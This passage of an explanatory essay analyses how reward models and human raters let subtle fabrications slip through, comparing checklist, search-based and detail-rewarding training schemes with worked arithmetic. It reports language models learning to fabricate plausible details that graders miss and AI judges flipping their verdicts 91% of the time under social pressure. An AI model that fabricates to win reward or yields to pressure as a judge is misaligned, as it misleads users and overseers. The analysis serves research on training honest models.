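Developers hope a reward model will learn a general preference for accuracy from the errors raters catch and apply it to the ones they miss. In the example with obvious and subtle fabrications, raters preferred the honest answer in 61.5% of all comparisons. A reward model that treated every fabrication alike would learn that average preference and penalise the subtle ones too.

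It could just as easily learn to penalise whatever made the obvious fabrications obvious, such as an odd tone or an absurd number. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, gives some reason to worry about this. It includes both wrong answers that models gave naturally and answers from models told to include subtle errors. Reward models were worse at identifying the natural errors, perhaps because deliberate ones leave traces in the wording.

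Arbitrary facts may have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays, where knowing thousands of them doesn't help anyone work out another. A reward model with no record of Teixeira's citizenship can't learn from other people's biographies that 2020 is right and 2023 wrong. It might learn that exact dates in biographies of little-known people are often wrong, which could still teach the language model to leave them out.

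A more promising approach is to reward the model for staying within its existing knowledge. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts based on what the starting model could state correctly, along with a reward model for truthfulness, and neither needs live searches. The language model gains reward for covering those facts and for making true claims, so it can learn when to stop. That could carry over to new subjects better than specific facts such as dates.

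Reward models can also add errors that the raters never made. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes tests that changed one feature of an answer at a time, such as its length, structure or use of jargon. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with most people in 39.4% of the tests.

### Checking claims by search

An AI rater that chooses the "better" answer has its own $q$ and $s$, and the same break-even rate applies. AI raters can also be easy to sway. Wu tested AI judges that had just chosen an answer and found that, under explicit social pressure, the typical judge switched its choice 91% of the time.

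Checking each claim changes the calculation more fundamentally. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward is 1 if retrieved documents support everything in an answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose such a checker catches a share $q_c$ of fabrications and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest answers. The average reward is $1-f$ for honest answers and $1-q_c$ for fabricated ones, so honesty pays whenever

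$$q_c > f$$

$s$ does not appear in this condition because the checker gives no credit for appealing detail. Any checker that does better than chance therefore makes the average reward favor honesty. The checker doesn't penalize fabrications it misses, but it gives them no extra reward either.

The all-or-nothing reward discourages long answers. If each of 40 claims has a 97.5% chance of passing, the whole answer passes only 36% of the time, and every further claim lowers the odds. The safest answer is a very short one or none. The method relies on the penalty for drift to keep the model giving useful answers, and it deliberately allows "I do not know" on short questions.

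Another approach is to reward detail as well as accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines an automatic accuracy score with an AI judge to reward accuracy, detail and relevance. Across six tests, this cut the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points and raised the level of detail by more than 20%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses both kinds of reward as baselines for a newer method, explains that the detail and relevance terms are meant to prevent overly short answers.

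Rewarding detail brings back a break-even rate. If a made-up date earns a detail bonus of 0.1, the checker's hit rate must exceed its false-alarm rate by at least 10 percentage points to offset the bonus. Better checkers can easily exceed that margin on well-documented subjects. On obscure subjects, a search may find nothing about either a true claim or a false one, and then the checker can't tell them apart any better than the rater could.

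These results come from published research and don't show how much such rewards have shaped commercial models. Developers can combine these rewards with preference scores. If raters notice 20% of fabrications and $s$ is 0.7, the honest answer trails by 0.24 in the preference score. A checker that catches 64% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers scores honest answers 0.59 higher on average, so a weight of about 0.41 on the checker's reward is enough to cancel the deficit. Fabrications that the checker misses keep their full advantage of 0.24, so developers also need to know which kinds both the raters and the checker miss.
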